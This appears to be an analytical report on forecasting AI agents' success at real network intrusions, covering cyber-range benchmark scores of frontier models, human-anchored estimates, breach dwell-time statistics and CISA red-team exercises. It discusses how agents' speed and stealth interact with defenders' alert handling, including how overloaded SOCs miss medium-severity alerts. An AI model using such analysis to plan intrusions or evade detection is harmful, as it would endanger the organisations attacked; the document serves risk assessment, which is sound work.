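| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |
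| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Whether a challenge was labelled Easy or Hard barely predicted whether GPT-5.6 Sol would solve it. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from Easy to the middle of the scale and again from the middle to Elite, but it was nine points higher on Hard than on Medium. That reversal may be chance, because nine points would be only about one standard error if each of those two bands held 60 challenges. But even if the true rates are equal, the step from Medium to Hard added little difficulty for this model.

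We can't yet conclude that humans and models find different things hard. The labels are predictions from each system's features, and nobody checked them by having people solve the challenges, so they could be poor predictions for humans and models alike. A real difference is still plausible, because tens of thousands of lines of unreadable code will exhaust a human researcher, while a model can work through them quickly. Irregular warned when it introduced SOLVE that difficulty for people and difficulty for models might differ.

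The Elite result shows some limit to the models' abilities. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, yet the model took over Zero Energy in every run it completed. These results are compatible because an Elite challenge may require an attacker to defeat the strongest protections on a device such as a modern phone, while even a carefully designed company network offers many combinations of accounts, permissions and services to try.

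### From single tasks to networks

Even with a perfect measure of expert hours for single tasks, evaluators would still have to decide whether 20 hours of CTF work is as difficult as a 20-hour intrusion. A 20-hour CTF may depend on one insight that a model never has. The 20 hours in The Last Ones are spread over 32 steps, an average of about 38 minutes each. A range like this may contain nothing very hard, but an agent can get stuck at any step. An agent that completed each of the 32 steps 96% of the time, with no second chances, would finish about 27% of its runs.

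GPT-5.3 Codex had one of the longest time horizons in the Lyptus study. But according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench despite strong results on single tasks, and it did worse when a task required long coordination or well-timed decisions.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the designers build these scenarios. They study real incidents, identify the decisions the attackers faced, and draw the possible routes as a tree that records what each step requires. Then they build a new, private network based on that tree. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, or simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled. A model can fail by losing track of which machines it controls or by pursuing a plan that its earlier mistake has made impossible. A short task would rarely expose either problem.

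GPT-6 Astra has closed much of this gap, succeeding at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. But it succeeded only 59% of the time, even though it scored 100% on single network-attack tasks. Multiplying its success rates on the parts would have predicted success nearly every time. Either the complete attacks contain harder steps than the single tasks do, or combining the steps is difficult in itself. In both cases, a score on single tasks overstates what the model can do in a complete attack.

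A complete operation can also take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the scoring method to whole operations. Predicting success on such an operation from a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours means extending the curve by several more doublings of task length, into a range where no evaluator has measured *b*.

#### What would a company's difficulty be?

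A task has a difficulty rating because its designer fixed the starting point, the goal and usually the route. A company's network has many possible routes, and the attacker needs only the easiest. If nine routes would each take an expert 200 hours and a tenth takes two hours with a reused password, the network is a two-hour task for anyone who finds the password. The company probably doesn't know that the tenth route exists, since it would have closed the route if it did, and an outside assessor probably doesn't know either.

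The difficulty also changes from week to week. Irregular notes that a challenge gets easier when someone publishes an attack technique and harder when the owner installs an update, so it treats two models' scores as comparable only if both come from the same version of the test at the same time. In CISA's case, the server the intruders first entered at the federal agency might have been much harder to break into two weeks earlier, before the flaw they used became public.

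An assessor could at best give a company a distribution of difficulties, such as a 10% chance that the easiest route takes an expert under five hours and a 50% chance that it takes under 50 hours. Combining this distribution with a model's success rate at each difficulty would give the model's average chance of success without defenders. To estimate the distribution, someone would have to attack many real networks and record how long each attempt took, including the failed ones.

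### Anchoring the scale to people

Another approach compares the agent with professional attackers instead of measuring difficulty. Evaluators recruit professionals whose success rate on live networks is known, for example from authorised tests, and put them through the same range as the agent. They then work out how the professionals' range scores relate to their live success rates, and use that relation to estimate the agent's live success rate from its range score.

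Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of professionals finishes the range in 40% of attempts and reaches its objective in 30% of live attacks, while a second group finishes the range in 80% of attempts and reaches its objective in 60% of live attacks. An agent that finishes the range in 60% of attempts is halfway between the two groups, so its estimated chance of success on a live network under this method would be 45%.

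The appeal is that the professionals' live records already include defenders, untidy networks and everything else that the range leaves out. Nobody has to estimate these effects one by one. But the method needs a strong assumption, which is that for every range score *s*,

Pr(live success | score *s*, model) = Pr(live success | score *s*, person).

For the method to work, a person and a model with the same range score must be equally likely to succeed on a live network. Designers of psychological tests call this measurement invariance, and they check it before using one test to compare different groups. Checking it here requires live success rates for both people and models, but the models' rates are what the method is supposed to predict.

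The most obvious reason the assumption could fail is stealth. A range without defenders doesn't measure it, but the professionals' records on real networks depend on it. This may matter little for human attackers, because people who attack companies for a living practise technique and stealth on the same jobs and probably improve at both together. A model's technique can improve without its stealth improving too. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average score on complete attacks more than doubled, while Irregular found the evasion score essentially unchanged.

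The error could be large. Suppose professionals who finish the range 80% of the time also stay undetected for long enough in 75% of live attacks, and so succeed in 60%. An agent with the same range score that stays undetected only 25% of the time would succeed in 20%, but an estimate based on the human anchor would be 60%. The estimate would be too low if a model were stealthier than people with the same score.

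Irregular deals with part of this problem in SOLVE+ by scoring operational security, which includes evading defences, separately from the technical work. But its formula gives the most weight to the hardest skill. A step that scores 3.0 for building the attack and 1.9 for operational security gets 3.2 overall, only slightly more than it would with no defences to evade. The formula may be reasonable for rating difficulty, but it can't be used to calculate P, because if defenders catch an attacker three times out of four, P falls by three-quarters, however easy the technical work was.

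Patience affects the result in a less predictable way. A professional on a live job can wait several days for an administrator to log in, but a 15-hour run can't test whether an agent would do the same. An agent doesn't need sleep and uses no tokens while it waits, so it could in principle be more patient than any person. It could also issue a week's worth of commands in an afternoon, which would shorten its time in the network but create a burst of unusual activity for defenders to notice.

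The choice of target matters because professional testers attack the organisations that hire them, while criminals can look for easier victims. A company that pays for a test probably takes more care over security than most. If attacks succeed 60% of the time against half of all companies and 10% of the time against the rest, a tester assigned companies at random will succeed in 35% of jobs. A criminal who can tell the two groups apart can attack only the weaker one and succeed 60% of the time, without being any better at breaking in. A range with a single network also can't measure how well an agent chooses its targets.

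Evaluators would also need many professionals to fit the relation well, because the measured rate for one with a true success rate of 30% and ten live jobs has a standard error of about 14 points. The range also has to be hard enough that everyone fails sometimes, because an agent with a perfect score, like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, could be as good as the best professional or far better.

The anchor is more reliable if evaluators use it only to estimate O, the time to objective, and use other evidence to estimate the chance of detection. Even then, an agent that halves the professionals' time on a range may not halve it on a live network. Part of the time there may be spent waiting for other people to do something, such as log in or open a file, and a faster attacker can't speed that up. Suppose professionals need 30 hours for a range and average 80 on live networks, and an agent needs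 15 for the range. Scaling in proportion gives the agent 40 hours on a live network. If 50 of the professionals' 80 hours are waiting, the agent needs 65, which is the 50 hours of waiting plus half of the other 30.

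## How long do real intruders go unnoticed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

A range without defenders can help estimate the time to objective, O, but not the detection time, D. Most public evidence on D comes from security companies, which publish yearly statistics on the intrusions they investigate. Their best-known figures run from 22 seconds to 247 days, mainly because they measure different things.

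### Mandiant's median

The most quoted figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a global median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, a security news aggregator.

The overall median covers very different kinds of intruder. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities and so enter the network as employees. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers hide on network equipment that can't run EDR, averaged 393 days. Compared with 2024, slightly fewer intrusions were discovered within a week, and more took between a week and six months to discover.

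Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 days to 14 largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% of the groups it observed, while espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%. A shift like that can raise the overall median even if defenders find every type of intruder as fast as before.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. The median dwell time was nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it. In ransomware cases, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time, the victim found the intrusion 41% of the time, and an outsider reported it 15% of the time.

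The 22-second figure applies to intrusions in which criminals divide the work. One group gains initial access, for example through a malicious advertisement, and passes it to a second group that steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection.

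The 22 seconds measure the time until the second group has access, which it may not use until much later. They don't measure how long an attack takes or how long it goes undetected. But with a hand-off this fast, a ransomware gang may already have access when an alert reports a seemingly minor infection.

### The other clocks

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a much shorter median dwell time of three days for 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. The median was five days for clients who called Sophos in after an attack and two days for the rest, whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Among the clients who called for help, the median for cases without ransomware was six days. The median for ransomware cases must have been five days or less, since an overall median lies between the medians of its two parts.

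Sophos also found that half of the attackers tried to reach the victim's Active Directory within 3.4 hours of getting in. When attackers stole data, they did so about 79 hours after the start of the attack and less than two hours before detection.

Breakout time is the time from an attacker's initial access to the first move to another system. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average for criminal groups fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, measures the time to data theft. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the fastest intrusions among more than 750 major incidents reached that point in 72 minutes, a quarter of the time a year earlier.

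The longest figures come from IBM's studies of data breach costs with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that, in the latest edition, 602 breached organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 days to contain it, or 247 days in total. Only the 183 days are comparable with a dwell time.

| Measure | The clock starts at | The clock stops at | Latest figure |
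|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | First group's access | Second group's access | Median 22 seconds |
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Initial access | First move to another system | Average 29 minutes |
| Time to data theft (Unit 42) | Initial access | Theft of data | 72 minutes for the fastest |
| Time to Active Directory (Sophos) | Initial access | First attempt to reach it | Median 3.4 hours |
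| Time to data theft (Sophos) | Start of the attack | Theft of data | About 79 hours |
| Dwell time (Sophos) | Start of the attack | Detection | Median 3 days |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | Start of the intrusion | Discovery, including by the attacker's announcement | Median 14 days |
| Time to identify (IBM) | The breach | Identification | Mean 183 days |
| Time to contain (IBM) | Identification | Containment | Mean 64 days |

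### Why the figures can't be combined

The first five rows describe how fast attackers work. A company that never detected an intruder could still contribute data to all five, so they are evidence about O and contain almost no information about D. The two dwell times and IBM's time to identify are closer to D, and IBM's time to contain is closer to the response time, R. An average across the rows would not estimate O, D or R.

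Subtracting one row from another is just as risky, because the rows can describe different sets of intrusions. The median dwell time of 72 hours in the Sophos figures includes attacks that ended before the intruder stole anything, while the 79 hours for data theft covers only intrusions where theft happened. In those intrusions, the theft came before detection, so the seven-hour difference doesn't mean that defenders typically detect intruders before they steal data.

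The two-hour figure for the time between theft and detection has a similar problem, because it includes only attacks that got as far as theft. If defenders removed nine out of ten intruders on the first day and the tenth stole data on the fourth day, the figure would describe only the tenth.

Surveys of victims select cases in the same way. *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders by ExtraHop, a network security company, in which 49% of ransomware victims noticed the attack only after the attackers had stolen data. An organisation that evicts a gang from the first machine may never find out that the gang planned to use ransomware, so it wouldn't count itself as a victim. The 49% is therefore not the chance that an intruder gets data out unnoticed.

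CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes covers only attackers who reached a second system. A few slow intrusions can pull up the average, so the typical breakout is probably faster. Unit 42's 72-minute figure describes the fastest attacks, so it doesn't show how long a typical attack takes.

#### A mean of 183 days and a median of 14

IBM's figure is a mean and Mandiant's is a median. Long intrusions raise a mean much more than a median, but that can't easily explain the whole difference. If the median intrusion lasts 14 days, the faster half averages between 0 and 14 days. For the overall mean to be 183 days, the slower half would have to average between 352 and 366 days, about three times the median for Mandiant's espionage cases.

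A better explanation is that the two reports cover different events. For the previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), interviewers asked people at 600 organisations about breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Malicious attacks caused 51% of these breaches, human error 26% and IT failures 23%, so about half involved no intruder to detect.

The results also vary little by cause. The mean time to identify a breach ranged from 162 days, for physical security problems and for mistakes by insiders, to 196 days, for attacks through a supplier. Even breaches that the attacker disclosed took an average of 183 days to identify. Staff would probably notice a stolen laptop much sooner than a quiet intruder, so the narrow range raises doubts about how well interviews measure these times. IBM warns that margins of error can't be applied to its results because the sampling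 was not scientific.

#### Who publishes the numbers

All of these companies sell security products or services. IBM's page on the 2026 edition, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), offers the company's data security products below the findings, and CrowdStrike invites readers to try its software. Alarming figures help these companies sell, as do figures that show their customers doing better than everyone else.

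This is a reason to be more careful with the interpretations than with the raw counts. Sophos concludes that proactive monitoring gives better outcomes, and the median dwell time is two days for its monitored customers against five for its other cases. But companies that pay for monitoring probably differ from those that don't, and their cases reach Sophos earlier. A monitoring team will open a case for a suspicious login that leads nowhere, while few companies would hire incident responders for such a login. Some of the three-day gap would therefore exist even if monitoring had no effect. Sophos publishes a redacted version of its data, so others can check the calculations.

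### Which intrusions are missing?

Dwell-time statistics leave out undiscovered intrusions. If a fraction *u* of intrusions is never found, the true median is the time by which defenders have found a fraction 0.5/(1 − *u*) of the cases they will ever find, rather than half of them. If *u* is 20%, that fraction is 62.5%. If *u* is above 50%, there is no median, because most intrusions are never found.

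Nobody knows *u*. Outsiders alerted the victim in about a third of Mandiant's cases, and some of those victims might never have noticed otherwise. Sophos's investigators often see intruders enter quietly, copy data and leave without contacting the victim. They only see intruders who left enough evidence for an investigation, and others presumably left none.

The figures also leave out intrusions that haven't been discovered yet. An espionage group that broke in during 2025 and stays undetected for 393 days can't appear in the statistics for 2025. Most of the BRICKSTORM cases that do appear began a year or more before anyone found them, so they partly reflect the defences of 2024.

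The statistics also miss intruders whom defenders stop within minutes. If an EDR tool isolates the first machine and an analyst resets a password, the company usually has no reason to call an incident-response firm. Leaving out these cases makes defenders look slower than they are, which is the opposite of the error caused by leaving out undiscovered intrusions. Nobody has the data to tell whether the two errors cancel out or one is much larger.

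The choice of clients alone can change the measured dwell time. Sophos's median fell from four days to two in its 2025 edition, and SecurityBrief UK attributed the drop to the addition of cases from monitored customers, which now make up 69% of the total. Client size probably matters too. In the latest Sophos data, 84% of the organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees, and a small manufacturer is not very representative of a government department or a large bank.

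#### Reconstructing the start date

The end of a dwell time is usually on record, because it is the day someone noticed the intrusion. Investigators have to work out the start from whatever evidence remains. Even in the British Library's detailed timeline, the start is only the earliest trace that investigators found.

Logs often don't go back far enough. Mandiant points out that many organisations keep them for 90 days, which is too short to reveal how a BRICKSTORM intruder first got in. Sophos found that problems with log retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep only seven days of records by default, and a few keep only 24 hours. Some attackers also delete logs or falsify the dates on files.

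Logs that cover only a short period tend to make long intrusions look shorter. This can lower the median only if it moves cases from above the median to below it. If investigators record a 393-day intrusion as 90 days, Mandiant's median stays at 14 days, because both numbers are above it. But if they can see only the last seven days of a 30-day intrusion, it would count as seven days, and enough such cases would lower the median.

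Investigators may instead leave out a case whose start they can't date. Sophos set aside incidents that it couldn't clarify sufficiently. Evidence of when an attack began is often thin. For a chart covering four types of attack over almost three years, Sophos could establish the starting time in only 321 cases, although its latest year alone contributed 661 cases of all types. If the undatable intrusions are mostly the long ones, dropping them shortens the published dwell time.

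The starting point for dwell time is ambiguous when one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the attack. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise by another group. Suppose the first group infected a machine on 1 March, and the ransomware gang first used it on 20 March and was discovered on 22 March. The dwell time is 21 days from the infection, or two days from the gang's first use of the machine. The 21-day figure is a fair measure of what the defenders missed, but the two-day figure is a better guide to how much time they had to stop the gang after it began its attack.

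### When the attacker ends the count

Ransomware gangs eventually reveal themselves to demand payment. The demand ends the dwell time even if the defenders detected nothing, so a short dwell time may only reflect a quick attack, as it would at the British Library.

This example uses 100 invented intrusions. In 50 of them, the attacker demands a ransom on day 5. Defenders find another 30 on day 30, and nobody ever finds the remaining 20.

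The published statistics would cover the 80 known cases. Of these, 50 have a dwell time of 5 days and 30 have a dwell time of 30 days, so the reported median would be 5 days, even though the defenders had not found any intruders by day 5.

Medical trials have a similar problem when patients leave before researchers can see how long they survive. Statisticians call these observations censored. If a patient leaves after five months, the analysis should record that they survived at least five months, without counting the departure as a death. Similarly, we know that the defenders in each ransom case needed more than five days to find the intruder, but not how much more.

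The usual tool for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It takes each day on which defenders find someone and multiplies together the shares of intruders who get through those days unfound:

S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), over all days *i* up to *t*.

Here S(*t*) is the estimated probability that an intruder is still undetected after day *t*, *d*ᵢ is the number of intruders defenders detect on day *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the number still undetected and under observation just before that day. The median detection time is the first day on which S(*t*) is 50% or less.

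In the example, the defenders find nobody until day 30, so S stays at 100% until then. The 50 ransom cases drop out after day 5, which leaves 50 intruders. On day 30 the defenders find 30 of those 50, and S falls to 1 − 30/50, or 40%. The median detection time is therefore 30 days, six times the published figure.

Correcting for ransom demands doesn't correct for the intrusions that nobody knows about. The calculation above includes the 20 intruders whom nobody found, but a real data set would leave them out. Without them, the defenders find all 30 of the remaining intruders on day 30, and S falls to zero. The median is still 30 days, but the estimate now implies that every intruder gets caught by then. Leaving out more undiscovered intruders would distort the median too. If there had been 40 instead of 20, the full calculation would have had no median, because the defenders would have found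 only 30 out of 70 and S would have stopped at 57%.

#### The assumption behind the 30 days

The method assumes that the ransom cases, if they had continued, would have been as hard to detect as the others. Write E for the day on which the attacker would end the intrusion by announcing it. Then for every day *t*,

Pr(D = *t* | D ≥ *t*, E ≥ *t*) = Pr(D = *t* | D ≥ *t*).

In words, learning that the attacker has not yet made an announcement must not change the chance that the defenders find the intruder today. This condition holds if D and E are independent. We can't check the condition from the 100 cases, because nobody sees what would have happened after day 5 if the gangs had stayed quiet.

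The 30-day estimate depends on the assumption, and without it the data fit almost any answer. If the defenders would have found all 50 ransomware intruders on day 6, the median detection time would be 6 days. If they would never have found any of the 50, they would have caught only 30 of the 100 intruders, too few for there to be a median.

The 30-day estimate could be too long or too short. Sophos suggests that attackers rushing to finish before defenders stop them may leave more signs of their activity than they intend, which could make them easier to notice. In that case, defenders would have found the ransomware gangs sooner than the other intruders, and 30 days is too long. But gangs may also finish most often at companies with weak monitoring. If so, those companies would have needed more than 30 days to find them, and the estimate is too short.

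Attackers also choose when to end the intrusion. Sophos found that they deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. If business hours are 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday, they take up 50 of the 168 hours in a week, so attackers who picked times at random would still deploy about 70% of their ransomware outside them. Attackers therefore do prefer off-hours, when fewer people are likely to be watching and defenders are least likely to react, but less strongly than the 88% suggests.

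Researchers could weaken the assumption by applying the method separately to each group of similar organisations, for example small companies with outside monitoring and large ones with their own SOC. Detection and ransom times would then have to be independent only within each group. This would require individual case records with the date and source of each discovery, but most firms publish only medians and percentages.

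We need no such assumption to say that the defenders in the example found 30 of the 100 intruders before anything else ended the intrusion. That figure applies to these defenders facing this mix of attackers, and it wouldn't carry over to a faster attacker. A forecast for AI agents needs an estimate of detection time that would carry over, so that it can be combined with the agent's own attack time.

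#### How much does this change the real figures?

In the example, attackers announced 50 of the 80 known cases. They announced only 14% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data, so the correction to its overall median would probably be smaller. But they announced 44% of the ransomware cases in that data, so a median dwell time for ransomware is a much weaker measure of how quickly defenders find intruders.

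Calls from outsiders cut observation short in the same way. If the police phone a company on day 25, nobody learns when its own team would have found the intruder. Mandiant's nine-day median covers only intrusions that victims found themselves. It excludes all the cases in which the company was too slow and someone else noticed first, so it isn't the time a typical company needs. An estimate of how quickly a company's own staff and tools detect intruders would have to treat both outsiders' reports and attackers' announcements as censored, which would affect 48% of the cases.

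Censoring also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose defenders always need 30 days to find an intruder. In the first year, 40 out of 100 intruders demand a ransom on day 5 and the defenders find the other 60 on day 30, so the reported median is 30 days. In the second year, 60 demand a ransom on day 5 and the defenders find the other 40 on day 30, so the median is 5 days. This would look like a sixfold improvement in detection, but the only change is that more intruders demanded a ransom on day 5.

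A similar effect may explain part of the fall in Mandiant's median from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, since ransomware began to surge in 2020, according to IBM. Better detection has probably contributed too, since victims now find a larger share of intrusions themselves. IBM's mean time to identify a breach fell only from 191 days in 2017 to 181 in 2025, but its sample differs too much from Mandiant's to settle the question. Sophos attributes shorter dwell times both to attackers working faster and to many defenders detecting them sooner.

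Fast AI agents could lower the published figures further. Suppose agents carried out the 50 ransomware attacks in the original example and made their demands after 15 hours, roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy. Suppose also that the defenders still noticed nothing, despite the burst of activity. The reported median dwell time would fall from 5 days to 15 hours, even though the defenders would find the same 30 intruders on the same day as before.

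## What do authorised attacks on real networks show about the chance of being caught?

Breach statistics give an unreliable detection time, D, because investigators have to reconstruct when each intrusion began and never see the intrusions that nobody found. Red-team exercises avoid both problems because the attackers know when they got in and can report intrusions that the defenders missed.

A red team chooses a goal, such as control of the network, and tries to reach it as a real intruder would. A penetration tester instead tries to find as many weaknesses as possible in an agreed set of systems, usually with the knowledge of the people who run them. In a red-team exercise, the organisation doesn't tell its defenders, and only a few insiders, called trusted agents, know about it. Defenders who find something suspicious can have it checked against the red team's activity. This check, called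 deconfliction, establishes when they detected the team.

### Five organisations

CISA runs authorised attacks on the networks of government bodies and critical infrastructure operators, and since 2023 it has occasionally published the results. Four of its advisories cover five organisations.

The earliest report, from CISA (2023), describes a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with what CISA considered a mature security posture. The team found no easy way in through the operator's more than three million internet addresses, so it sent tailored phishing emails to seven employees, two of whom fell for them. It then took over a domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network, and reached workstations next to the two sensitive systems it was after. It got into neither system, because a request for a second proof of identity blocked one attempt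 and the team ran out of time for the other. Nobody noticed the team during this covert phase.

In early 2023 CISA attacked a large federal agency without notice in a SILENTSHIELD exercise, which imitates a long campaign by a foreign state. The team got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through phishing. It gained control of the whole Windows domain (all the accounts and machines the domain controllers manage) and moved into a partner organisation's network. After five months the agency's SOC had not asked about any of this activity. The team then told the SOC about the exercise and spent another three months helping it improve.

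CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, covers another infrastructure operator, where the team also worked for about three months. The team's phishing failed, but it found a web shell (a hidden page for running commands) that was probably left over from an earlier security test. It took over a domain controller about two weeks after getting in. Meanwhile, CISA had judged the opening dangerous enough to report to the operator, and the defenders started hunting only after that report. They took the affected site off the internet, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks cut the team back to four machines. The team still reached some of the sensitive systems, but not the network with the industrial equipment. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only watch.

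The newest advisory, from August 2026, covers two exercises that CISA ran at the same time. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that the team reached sensitive systems at a government organisation undetected, then read the SOC's email and saw alerts arrive without anyone responding. At a water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the SOC quarantined their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

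The trusted agents then gave the team a machine with the access the team would have had if nobody had caught it. From there the team reached sensitive systems and cloud services before the defenders noticed it again, on a machine bordering the industrial network. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, quotes CISA's summary that the team took full control of the domain at both organisations. A headline that the water organisation passed the test and a headline that it was fully compromised are therefore both fair, because they describe attacks from different starting points.

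| Organisation | Way in | Detected without a tip-off? | How far the team got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator (2022) | Phishing | No | Domain control, but not the sensitive systems |
| Federal agency (2023) | Unpatched server, phishing | Not by the SOC | Domain control and a partner's network |
| Infrastructure operator (published 2024) | Leftover web shell | No | Domain control and some sensitive systems |
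| Government organisation (published 2026) | Phishing from an internal address | No | Domain control and sensitive systems |
| Water organisation (published 2026) | Phishing | Yes, within minutes | Three workstations; domain control only after insiders gave it access |

The defenders detected the team without a tip-off in one of five cases, which gives a 95% interval of under 1% to 72%. Leaving out the access that insiders provided, the team gained control of the domain before eviction in four of the five cases. It reached the sensitive systems before eviction in three. The estimate of P for these human attackers is therefore 80% if the objective is control of the domain and 60% if it is the sensitive systems.

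The team also got a foothold in all five organisations. Starting outside the network may be only a small disadvantage for a skilled team with months to spend on one target, but it would be a larger one for an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies.

The timing may be more useful than the shares. Defenders either quarantined the machine within 20 minutes or had still not removed the team after weeks or months. In the 2024 case, the team needed two weeks for a domain controller. An AI agent that needed only 15 hours, roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would probably not have changed the result of any of the five original attacks. At the water organisation, 15 hours would still have been far too slow, and elsewhere the human team was already fast enough. The extra speed helps an attacker only where D + R falls between 15 hours and two weeks. The real intrusion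 at a federal agency in July 2024 lasted about 21 days, which is also outside that range.

Five cases are too few to estimate how many organisations fall inside it. The water organisation might fall inside it if its defenders had missed the team on the first three machines, because they noticed the team later.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

For defenders to catch an intruder, a tool usually has to raise an alert and someone has to act on it. The chance of detection is then

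Pr(detection) = Pr(alert) × Pr(action | alert).

In four of the five organisations, security tools raised at least one alert about the team before anyone tipped off the defenders, and in one of those four the alert led to prompt action. Multiplying the two fractions (4/5 × 1/4) gives the same one in five as before. With so few cases the fractions mean little by themselves, but in three of the four failures the tools had raised an alert and no prompt action followed.

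At the federal agency, EDR detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the payload of the first phishing email, but the defenders did not always read EDR alerts as part of their daily routine. Some system administrators noticed strange network behaviour and investigated it for weeks, but they worked separately from the SOC, which never heard about it. The team saw the administrators investigating and re-established its access elsewhere.

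The detection time in this case depends on what counts as detection. D was less than five months if detection means that the administrators became suspicious, but more than five months if it means that the people responsible for responding recognised an intrusion. We don't know how much more, because the team ended the secrecy. The later moment is better for estimating P, since the administrators' suspicions did not lead to an eviction. But a survey that asked the agency when it first saw signs of trouble might record the earlier one.

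The government organisation's SOC in the 2026 advisory received low- and medium-severity alerts about the red team, but thousands of false alarms, some of higher severity, buried them. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that the organisation had several SOCs, which used different EDR products and could not see each other's consoles. In one exchange, defenders could not establish who owned a server or what it did, so they closed the alert as a false positive. The alert that triggered the response at the water organisation was also only medium severity.

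A security operations centre's (SOC's) workload can matter more than the number of alerts an attacker causes. A SOC might receive 2,000 alerts a week, have time to read 200, and start with the most severe. If 500 false alarms rank above every medium alert, the staff never read a medium alert, so an intruder who triggers 50 of them is as safe as an intruder who triggers one. At a SOC that reads every alert, the first could lead staff to stop the attack. Counting the alerts an agent triggers on a cyber range would be useful, but we can't estimate the chance of detection from that count without knowing how the defenders handle alerts of that severity.

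#### Making noise on purpose

In the last phase of the 2022 and 2024 exercises, the team tried to get caught by carrying out 13 actions that defenders should notice, such as scanning the internal network, creating administrator accounts and sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine. Because the list of actions is fixed, this phase comes close to measuring a detection rate per action.

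At the 2022 operator, 10 of the 13 actions produced no reaction. Of the other three, one led the defenders to isolate a machine and send it for forensic examination, antivirus software dealt with another by removing a malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. (CISA's summary of the exercise nevertheless describes the organisation as having detected nothing, even in this phase. Anyone who compiles statistics from these advisories should work from the lists of events.)

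The operator in the 2024 advisory did better. In a rough sorting of the team's actions, four led to a block or a report to the defenders, four produced only an automatic correction, and five got no effective reaction at first. One of those five was the creation of a domain administrator account, for which the organisation had an alert that was switched off. When the team sent out the gigabyte of data, a proxy server probably stopped the first attempt, but the second succeeded. The organisation blocked the channel and removed the team's access to the machine hours later. In a tally of detections, this would count as a success for the defenders, even though a real thief would already have had the data.

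The 2022 result, three reactions to 13 actions (23%), is hard to turn into a hazard rate because the chances of a reaction to successive actions are unlikely to be independent. An organisation that doesn't monitor new administrator accounts will miss the tenth one as well as the first. If every noisy action independently had a 23% chance of a reaction, an attacker who took ten would get at least one reaction 93% of the time. Suppose instead that an organisation always notices 3 of the 13 kinds of action and never notices the rest. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it ten times then has a 23% chance of being noticed, the same as after doing it once.

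AI agents tend to retry failed actions, so their risk of being caught depends on whether defenders watch for that kind of action. Where defenders do, the first attempt may be enough to reveal the agent, but where they don't, hundreds of failed attempts may be no riskier than one. Even when a defence reacts, it may not remove the intruder from the network, as when antivirus software deletes only one file.

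### Professionals and agents on one live network

The best-known direct comparison of people and AI agents on a live network is a Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten security professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and the researchers asked them to work for at least ten hours.

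The researchers also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks their findings. They ran two versions for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. Weaknesses scored higher if they were more severe or took more skill to find and exploit.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
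| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

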